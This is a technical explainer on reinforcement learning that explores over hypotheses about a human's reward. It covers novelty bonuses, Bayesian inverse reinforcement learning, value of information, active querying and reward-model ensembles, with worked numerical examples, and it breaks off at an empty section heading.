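# Exploring over hypotheses about human reward rather than over states

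## Two things an agent can explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map or a board in chess, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to the result. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its task is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

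An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find a better one, so it has to explore. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe exploration as acting to maximize the novelty of experience, or the uncertainty of its outcome, instead of the return. Most exploration research concerns what the agent has yet to learn about its surroundings, such as rooms it has not entered or moves it has not tried. When the reward comes from a human, the agent may be able to predict exactly what each action will do and still have no idea which result the human prefers. It can then explore over reward hypotheses, which are candidates for the human's true reward function, by asking questions or by acting in ways that bring out evidence. Alignment researchers sometimes call learning to pursue a goal better "capability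 exploration", and learning what the goal should be "objective exploration".

### Return as visits times rewards

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of a policy $\pi$ is

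$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big].$$

This sum runs over time. Grouping its terms by state gives the same number in a more useful form, which Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, write as a scalar product:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f^\pi(s)\, r(s) = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

Here $f^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of times the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. For example, if this number is 3 for a state with reward 2 and 1 for a state with reward −1, the policy's return is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$.

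The two factors, the visit frequencies and the reward vector, correspond to the two unknowns. The visit frequencies depend on the policy and on how the world responds, not on the reward. The reward vector represents what the human values. An agent can improve its estimate of the frequencies by acting and observing what happens, but to learn the rewards it needs evidence that comes, directly or indirectly, from the human. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) make this split explicit in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent always observes transitions but sees a reward only if it takes a fixed penalty for querying it. In some environments, the agent's best plan is to learn the transitions before it learns anything about reward, so that it can direct its later queries to the states that matter.

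Which states matter follows from subtracting one return from another:

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \langle \mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}, \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward does not affect which policy is better. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a human whose tastes it does not know. The robot has four moves and can ask the human to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues point out that the reward of the opening position in chess cannot affect the choice of policy, because every game passes through it exactly once.

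### Bonuses for novel states

In state-novelty exploration, the agent usually trains on the reward $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the reward from the environment and $i_t$ is a bonus that is higher in unfamiliar states. The main versions differ in how they measure unfamiliarity.

The oldest is to count visits. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus is

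$$i_t = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

with $\beta$ setting its strength. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Raw counts break down in large domains such as video games, where almost no screen appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore introduced the pseudo-count, which they derive from how much a probability model raises its estimate for a screen after one more sighting of it. Similar screens then share their counts. The idea has since reached language models, where *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus to the training signal for reasoning.

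Another measure is prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use one neural network to turn each state into a list of features $\phi(s)$ and another to predict the next state's features from the current features and the action. The bonus is the size of the mistake:

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

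where $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction and $\eta$ a scaling factor. Familiar transitions produce small errors, but so far as the formula goes a television showing static is endlessly interesting, since nobody can predict its next frame. Pathak and colleagues reduce this problem by training the features to identify the agent's own actions, which gives the network no incentive to represent things that neither depend on the agent nor affect it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, change the prediction task instead. Their agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network on the current observation. That output contains no randomness once the observation is given, so the error mostly reflects how few similar observations the predictor has trained on.

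The third approach scores a whole policy by how evenly it spreads its visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, rescale the visit frequencies so that they sum to one, call the resulting distribution $d_\pi$, and look for the policy that maximizes its entropy:

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log d_\pi(s).$$

Entropy is highest when every state is equally likely. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, compute maximum-entropy policies without repeated trial runs, and present the objective as a way to pretrain an agent when no external reward is available. *SUN* (2026) combines novelty with how reachable a state is, and is also meant to explore the state space without task-specific reward.

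### When a visit does not reveal the reward

None of the three bonus formulas contains the reward function. This does little harm in an ordinary video game, because the agent also receives a sample of a state's reward each time it visits that state, so one counter is enough to track evidence about both transitions and rewards. Bellemare and colleagues accordingly describe the count bonus as covering uncertainty about both.

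With a human in the loop, an agent often visits a state without learning what it is worth. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting in which the environment returns no reward and the agent learns from a teacher who compares pairs of short clips of its behavior. Such an agent could visit a state a thousand times without the teacher ever judging a clip that bears on the state's worth. The count bonus would have fallen to about 3 percent of its starting value, but the agent would be as uncertain about the state's worth as it was at the start.

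*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a small corridor in which this goes badly wrong. A coin at the near end gives a small reward and a coin at the far end gives a large one, but the agent observes a coin's reward only if it first pushes a button, which has a negative reward. The agent is optimistic, meaning it starts with high estimates for everything and lowers them when it observes a smaller reward than it estimated. Unless it pushes the button, it observes no coin reward, so both estimates stay equally high and it takes the near coin because the trip is shorter. It can do this forever. The best policy is to collect the far coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button to discover that.

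One repair is to keep separate counts. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent one bonus for unknown transitions, which shrinks with every visit, and another for unknown reward, which shrinks only when the agent actually observed the reward. Leaving out the term for the cost of observing, the optimistic reward is

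$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = \bar{R}(s,a) + \frac{\beta_r}{\sqrt{N_{\text{obs}}(s,a)}} + \frac{\beta_p}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the rewards seen so far and $N_{\text{obs}}$ counts only visits with an observed reward. They give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task has not changed, and the human would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent receives no more of them. If the supervisor never returns, $N_{\text{obs}}$ stops growing and the bonus keeps drawing the agent back to states about which it can learn nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent assume the worst about a reward that it has failed to observe after enough attempts.

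Novelty bonuses can also fail at the job researchers designed them for, which is reducing the agent's uncertainty about the world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At startup the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The display shows random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows, so only inspection reduces its uncertainty about the machine. Yet over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the paper's count-based bonus skips inspection, and so does every policy that maximizes its discounted reward for surprising observations. In a separate three-state example, every policy with maximal state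 entropy picks a random, uninformative state and stays there.

Visiting new states can still be useful to an agent that is unsure about reward. In the setting of Krueger and colleagues, the agent can query only the state it currently occupies, so it has to reach a state before querying it. It therefore needs some way to judge whether the query justifies the trip.

### Posterior, information gain and value of information

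The starting point is a probability for each reward hypothesis. When the agent puts a query $q$ to the human and receives an answer $y$, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y) \propto P(y \mid r, q)\, P(r \mid \mathcal{D}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the earlier evidence. The result is the posterior. A hypothesis gains probability if it made the answer more likely than its rivals did.

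The rule needs a model of how people answer, $P(y \mid r, q)$. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two options have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_0$, the human prefers option 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_0)}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, the human picks each half the time. When one option's reward is higher by 1, the human picks it about 73 percent of the time, and when it is higher by 3, about 95 percent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to both. The scale of the rewards matters because it determines how often the human picks the option with the lower reward.

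Information gain measures how much an answer should narrow the posterior. It is the entropy of the unknown quantity $X$ minus the entropy that will remain, on average, after seeing the answer $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Exploration over hypotheses uses the same entropy formula as state-novelty exploration, but the agent lowers the entropy of its beliefs instead of raising the entropy of the states it visits. These beliefs may be about the reward function, the best policy or any other quantity of interest.

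An agent can gain information that makes no difference to what it does, like the robot that asks about the cherry. Value of information measures the difference in reward:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}].$$

The first term is the expected return of an agent that hears the answer before choosing its policy, and the second is the expected return of an agent that has to choose now. If the difference exceeds the cost of the query, asking is worthwhile. Asking can also be worthwhile when the difference is smaller, because several answers together may change a decision that one answer would not. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent that values only the next observation tends to stop asking too early.

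### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions and has two hypotheses about what the human wants.

| | Hypothesis 1 (probability 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Action B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent has to act now, it should take B, for a reward of 4. Suppose instead that it can first ask the human which hypothesis is true, and that the human answers truthfully. With probability 0.6 it hears "hypothesis 1", takes A and earns 10. With probability 0.4 it hears "hypothesis 2", takes B and earns 4. The expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so the answer is worth 7.6 − 4 = 3.6. The agent should ask the question if doing so reduces its reward by less than 3.6.

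The information gain from the same answer is 0.97 bits, the whole entropy of a 60–40 belief. If action B's reward were 12 instead of 4, the answer would still provide 0.97 bits but would have no value, because B would be the better action under both hypotheses. Even with the original rewards, information gain and the value of the answer peak at different probabilities. Information gain is greatest when the agent gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.5, where the answer's value is 3. The answer's value is greatest, at 4.2, when that probability is 0.7 and A and B have the same expected reward.

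With these rewards, replacing the truthful answer with a Bradley-Terry comparison of A and B changes little. Action A leads by 6 under hypothesis 1, so the human picks it 99.8 percent of the time. It trails by 14 under hypothesis 2, so the human almost never picks it. The comparison is worth 3.59. If all the rewards are divided by ten, however, the human picks A with probability 0.65 under hypothesis 1 and 0.20 under hypothesis 2. A truthful answer is then worth 0.36 and the comparison only 0.12.

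Finally, suppose the agent can also visit a state it has never seen. The state has no reward, and anything the agent might observe there is equally likely under both hypotheses. A count bonus would be at its maximum there, but the visit has no value because afterward the agent still gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.6, takes B and expects 4. The visit could have value if the state might contain a third action better than B, or a human willing to answer the question.

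## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behavior of a human, the demonstrator. Early algorithms returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a demonstration rarely contains enough information to identify just one. In their example, the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any of the three would explain the choice. They therefore compute a posterior over reward functions and treat each observed action as evidence, much like an answer to a query.

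### From an action to a posterior

The method begins with a prior, which is the agent's probability for each reward function before it sees any behavior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an agent that knows nothing about the task. A Gaussian prior centered at zero suits tasks where most states have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits tasks with a few valuable goals. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior that correlates the rewards of neighboring states. This prior recovered the true rewards more accurately than a uniform or Gaussian one.

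Next comes a model of how the demonstrator acts. Let $Q^*_r(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally under reward function $r$. The demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*_r(s,b)}}.$$

With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to $\alpha$ times the action values. The number $\alpha$ is the rationality parameter. At zero the demonstrator acts at random, and as it grows the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best action. The model also assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing reward instead of exploring, acts as if alone instead of trying to teach, and follows a policy that does not change over time. The actions are then independent once the reward function is fixed,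 so their probabilities multiply:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(r) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, r).$$

Suppose there are two reward hypotheses with equal prior probability, and the demonstrator takes an action that has value 3 under hypothesis 1, where the alternative has value 1. Under hypothesis 2 both actions have value 2. With rationality 1, the probability of the observed action is $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.88$ under hypothesis 1 and 0.50 under hypothesis 2. The posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is therefore

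$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.50} = 0.64.$$

A second identical choice raises the probability to 0.76, and a third raises it to 0.85. If the demonstrator had chosen the alternative the first time, the probability would have fallen to 0.19.

The rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly each action changes the agent's beliefs. At 0.1, the first choice would have raised the probability of hypothesis 1 only from 0.50 to 0.52. At 5, it would have raised it to 0.67, which is nearly the limit, because even a perfect demonstrator would take that action half the time under hypothesis 2. Choosing the alternative instead would have cut the probability of hypothesis 1 to about 1 in 10,000. An agent that overestimates the demonstrator's rationality can therefore nearly rule out the true hypothesis after one mistake by the demonstrator. The parameter also sets the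 unit of reward, since doubling every reward and halving $\alpha$ leaves all the action probabilities unchanged.

### Sampling reward functions

With two hypotheses the agent can compute the posterior by hand. In a world of 100 states, a reward function is a list of 100 numbers, and normalizing the posterior means integrating over all such lists. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through a space so that the time spent in each region is proportional to its probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward functions:

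1. Start at a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighboring reward function on the grid, chosen at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If it is not, compute a new one, starting from the old policy.
4. Move to the proposal if its posterior density is higher. If it is lower, move with probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay put.
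5. Repeat from step 2, and use the reward functions along the way as samples.

The ratio in step 4 does not require the normalizing integral. In the two-hypothesis example, a sampler at hypothesis 1 would accept a move to hypothesis 2 with probability 0.50/0.88 = 0.57 and would always accept the reverse move. In the long run it would spend 64 percent of its time at hypothesis 1, which matches the posterior.

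For an agent that has to act without further evidence, these samples are easy to use. Return is linear in reward, so a policy's expected return over the posterior is simply its return under the average reward function:

$$\mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}] = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r} \mid \mathcal{D}] \rangle.$$

The agent can average its samples and plan once. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than an earlier algorithm that gave a single answer, and its policies lost less return.

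Step 3 takes the most computation, because evaluating a proposed reward function requires solving a planning problem to find its optimal action values. Starting from the old policy helps when the optimal policy has changed only slightly, but the sampler may still need thousands of proposals. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided the rewards are small enough. They noted that rescaling the rewards to meet this condition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that rescaling does change the likelihood, and so the posterior. Without rescaling, the bound grows exponentially.

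Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the planning step by running the calculation in the other direction. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes action values and works out the reward that would produce them:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

This takes one step of arithmetic. In a grid of 9 states, PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds per effective sample (counted after correcting for similarity between successive samples) and ValueWalk needed 0.20 seconds. With 144 states, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds and ValueWalk needed 0.77. Part of that gap came from ValueWalk's better rule for making proposals, since PolicyWalk took 18 seconds with the same rule.

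Even so, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already introduced AVRIL, which runs in minutes because it fits an approximate posterior directly instead of sampling. But AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the action values, which makes it overconfident about the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced QVIRL, which fits a distribution over the action values as well as the reward. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward about 90 percent of the time, while AVRIL's did so 52 percent of the time. The simulated demonstrators in these grids choose actions exactly as the likelihood assumes, so the calibration result may not carry over to people. QVIRL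 also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and scored about as well as a leading method that provides no posterior.

The same grids show how uncertainty about reward can discourage exploration. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. Bajgar and colleagues scored policies by their average return in the worst tenth of cases under the posterior, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored −4. It did not avoid states about which the demonstrations gave little information. An agent that plans cautiously avoids such states unless it can ask about them.

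### Choosing which demonstrations to request

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the agent picks a state and asks the demonstrator what to do there. Lopes and colleagues query the state where the demonstrator's behavior is most uncertain under the posterior over reward functions. For each sampled reward function, the agent computes how likely the demonstrator would be to take each action in each state. For each state and action, it bins these probabilities across the samples and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram. It then averages the entropies over actions and queries the state with the highest average. Choosing states by uncertainty about reward alone would work poorly, because the demonstrator's choice provides no information in a state with only one available action.

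Hypotheses about the reward can disagree about the demonstrator's action probabilities and still agree on which action is best. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-state example. The version here uses smaller rewards, because the paper's rewards give probabilities so close to 1 that the bins would probably merge them. In the first state, the agent knows which of two actions is better, but the difference in reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. With rationality 2, the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.73 or 0.88, and the entropy is 1 bit. In the second state, each action independently has reward 2 with probability 0.1 and reward 3 with probability 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.86 bits. The rule queries the first state because its entropy is higher, even though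 no answer there can change the agent's policy.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) looks instead for states where the agent's current policy might do badly. In the paper's example, a human who places a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the center, anywhere on the table, or above a cup, and a robot that guesses wrong will make mistakes when the table changes. For each sampled reward function and each starting state, the algorithm computes how much less return the current policy would get than the optimal one. It then takes a high percentile of each state's losses, such as the 95th, and queries the state where this percentile is greatest. The agent stops asking once the percentile is below a chosen threshold in every state.

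In random grids, this method, ActiveVaR, reduced the loss faster than Lopes and colleagues' rule. Brown and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot shows a short run of behavior and the human marks the good and bad parts. A method based on information gain learned more from each query, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

The loss from a starting state includes mistakes made later, so ActiveVaR can query too early on the path. Bajgar and colleagues describe a first state with actions worth 2 and −2, both of which lead to a second state with actions worth 10 and −10. The agent does not know which action has which value in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst possible loss is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, a clear answer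 in the first lowers its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one in the second would lower it to 1.

Their alternative considers each decision separately, classifying the current policy's action in a state as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each other action. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about these labels. They prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that is probably close to optimal, the first such guarantee for active learning from noisy demonstrators. The limit is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, rationality 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90 percent chance of losing less than 0.1, the formula gives more than a trillion demonstrations. In experiments on grids of 100 states, a variant of the method met that standard within about 50 demonstrations.

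The variant weights each possible mistake by how often the policy visits the state. In those grids, which had only two starting states, it beat ActiveVaR, the unweighted version and a method that seeks information about the reward function itself. In smaller grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR and the information-based methods performed about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from ignoring states the agent will rarely reach.

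Bajgar and colleagues also tested a rule that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, which requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's next actions are hardest to predict. One grid contained a jail cell in which every action has the same effect. A demonstrator in the cell acts at random, so the rule requested demonstrations from the cell every time, and they provided no useful information. An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck in front of television static in much the same way. An overconfident posterior can also stall learning. In the 2026 experiments, active learning with AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries, while QVIRL nearly matched the much slower ValueWalk.

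### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function by hand, and an agent that takes it literally will also obey its mistakes and omissions. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer had particular training environments in mind and chose a reward that produces good behavior there. If $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward and $\pi_{\tilde{r}}$ is the policy it produces in training, then

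$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r) \propto e^{\alpha\, G_r(\pi_{\tilde{r}})},$$

where $G_r$ is the return under the true reward $r$. The demonstrator's choice of action has become the designer's choice of reward function, and Bayes' rule again provides the posterior. The normalizing sum now runs over every reward the designer could have written, and each of these requires its own planning problem, so the method needs approximations.

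In their main example, a designer trains a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. Two hypotheses that differ only in whether lava has reward 0 or −10 give the written reward the same probability, because no training map contains lava. The agent's belief about lava therefore does not change, and it remains uncertain about lava's true reward even if the written reward assigns lava a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this posterior with cautious planning, which leads the robot around the lava. An agent could also use this uncertainty to choose what to ask the designer about.

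### What behavior cannot reveal

More data does not always narrow the posterior to one reward function. Lopes and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy, which further demonstrations can remove, from ambiguity that remains even when the agent knows the policy exactly. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A noisy demonstrator would act at random under zero reward, so non-random behavior rules out this case, but much ambiguity remains.

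Adding any number $c(s)$ to the values of all the actions in state $s$ leaves the action probabilities in the softmax formula unchanged. By the equation that turns action values into rewards, the new reward function is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[c(s')].$$

Even unlimited demonstrations would leave one free number per state in the reward function. In a grid of 64 states with four actions each, that is 64 of 256 dimensions, and only the prior could choose among the reward functions that remain. ValueWalk's posterior was ambiguous on a grid of nine squares, where the demonstrator always headed for a goal that ended the episode. The goal might have had a positive reward, or it might have had a slightly negative one and the demonstrator was escaping squares that were worse.

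All of this assumes that the agent knows how the demonstrator turns reward into behavior. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann among their grounds for saying that demonstrations do not generally identify rewards robustly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an agent that must infer both a reward function and a planner, meaning a rule that maps reward functions to policies. Many pairs produce exactly the same behavior:

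- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever the human in fact does;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that ignores reward and always produces the human's policy, with any reward at all.

In the worked update, rationality 1 with action values 3 and 1 gives the same probability, 0.88, as rationality −1 with values −3 and −1. Both hypotheses in such a pair assign the same probability to every observation, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value.

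Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the pairs in the list are about as simple as any explanation of the human's policy can be. A realistic account of human biases and values is likely to be more complex. The agent therefore needs assumptions about human rationality that it cannot learn from behavior alone, such as requiring $\alpha$ to be positive. A wrong model of the human can also affect whether an agent accepts shutdown.

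### When the ambiguity matters

An agent may not need to know the reward function exactly to choose a good policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm the ambiguity can do. They call the reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set, $\mathcal{R}$, and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over that set:

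$$\min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[G_r^* - G_r(\pi)\big],$$

where $G_r^*$ is the best possible return under $r$. They call the resulting number the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If the demonstrator is optimal and the agent will act in the same environment, copying the demonstrator loses nothing under any feasible reward. The uninformativeness is then zero, however many reward functions fit.

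Ambiguity about the reward matters when the agent has to act in a different environment. For example, the grid of nine squares could gain a second exit that is closer to the start and has a reward of zero. If the demonstrator was trying to escape, the agent should take the new exit, but if the goal is valuable enough, it should still walk to the goal. Likewise, the terms in $c(s)$ cancel out only under the original transitions, so two reward functions with the same optimal policy in one environment can have different optimal policies in another. Demonstrations in the second environment could then distinguish them.

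In the first section's worked example, action A earned 10 under hypothesis 1 and −10 under hypothesis 2, while action B earned 4 under both. If both hypotheses are feasible, many existing algorithms plan for an arbitrary one of them. An agent that plans for hypothesis 1 takes A, and its loss is 14 if hypothesis 2 is true. Always taking B limits the loss to 6. Taking A with probability 0.3 and B otherwise gives an expected loss of 4.2 under either hypothesis.

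This 4.2 is also the most that a truthful answer could be worth in the example, reached when hypothesis 1 has a probability of 0.7. The two values match because of the minimax theorem of game theory, which implies that when an agent can randomize among policies, its smallest worst-case loss equals the highest value that full information could have under any prior. If the uninformativeness is zero, no question about reward is worth asking, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the feasible reward functions.

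## Reward ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty in neural networks

When the reward depends on images, robot movements or text, a table with one reward for each state is impractical. Developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that takes a situation or a piece of text and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network's weights until its Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the human's comparisons as well as possible. This produces a single reward function, but exploring over reward hypotheses also requires knowing which other reward functions remain plausible.

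### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Each setting of the weights is a reward hypothesis, so the posterior is a distribution over weights. Bayes' rule still applies, but Markov chain Monte Carlo would take far too long to explore such a large space. A Gaussian approximation is simpler but needs a covariance for every pair of weights. A small network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, so its covariance matrix has about 29 million entries. A network with a billion weights would need a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries. Practical methods therefore keep a few complete networks, or a simple distribution over a small part of one.

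### Ignorance and noise

These methods need to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more feedback removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in human answers, and it remains however much feedback the agent collects. A single predicted probability cannot distinguish them. Suppose four reward models predict how likely a human is to prefer the first option in each of two pairs:

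| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Pair B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

The average prediction is the same for both pairs, with an entropy of 1 bit. For pair A, all of that bit is noise because every model rates the options as equally good, so an answer favors no model over the others. For pair B, each model predicts one answer with near certainty, and noise accounts for only 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, and an answer would show which models are probably right. After one answer, the probability that a second human gives the same answer is still 50 percent for pair A but rises to 91 percent for pair B. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use joint predictions, which cover several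 answers together, to test whether a network separates ignorance from noise.

Reward models can also appear to disagree when they predict the same preferences. If one model gives two responses rewards of 1 and 3 and another gives them 11 and 13, both predict an 88 percent chance that the second response is preferred. Comparisons do not determine the constant that separates the two models' rewards, so developers often add a training penalty that keeps each model's rewards centered on zero.

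### Ensembles with random starts and random priors

A reward ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons, often in a different order or on a different random sample of them. Their predictions tend to agree where the data constrain them and may differ elsewhere. The average of their outputs is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation is the estimate of uncertainty. After a new comparison, every member usually trains again on all the comparisons so far, so the agent has to store the data as well as the networks.

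An ensemble's storage and computation grow with the number of members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward models based on a language model with two billion parameters. Each took up 9.34 GB, or about 90 GB in total. Ten small output layers, or heads, on one shared, frozen network took up about 9.34 GB altogether, with 20,480 trainable weights. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads worked about as well for training a policy as three complete models.

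Random starting weights are a poor substitute for a prior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if an agent has only ever seen rewards of zero, every member of its ensemble may predict zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited. They give each member a second random network $p_k$ that never changes:

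$$r_k(x) = f_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x).$$

Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$, so that the sum fits a slightly perturbed copy of the data. $f_{\theta_k}$ compensates for $p_k$ where there are data, but elsewhere the differences between the random networks remain. Each member requires storing and running one more network.

An example with one unknown number shows why this works. Suppose a reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a human rates it 2, with noise of variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Each ensemble member draws $p$ from the prior and a perturbed rating $y$ from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, then finds the $w$ that minimizes $(y - p - w)^2 + w^2$. Its estimate, $p + w = (p + y)/2$, has mean 1 and variance 0.5 across members, the same as the posterior. Without the random prior and the perturbation, every member would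 estimate 1 and the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove the match for linear models with Gaussian noise. The match is not exact for neural networks, but *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that random priors were crucial for improving on the joint predictions of plain ensembles.

Dropout uses less memory than an ensemble because it stores only one network. It switches off random units and treats each resulting network as a member of an ensemble. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that copying the whole dataset many times does not narrow the spread of dropout's predictions.

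### Networks with an index

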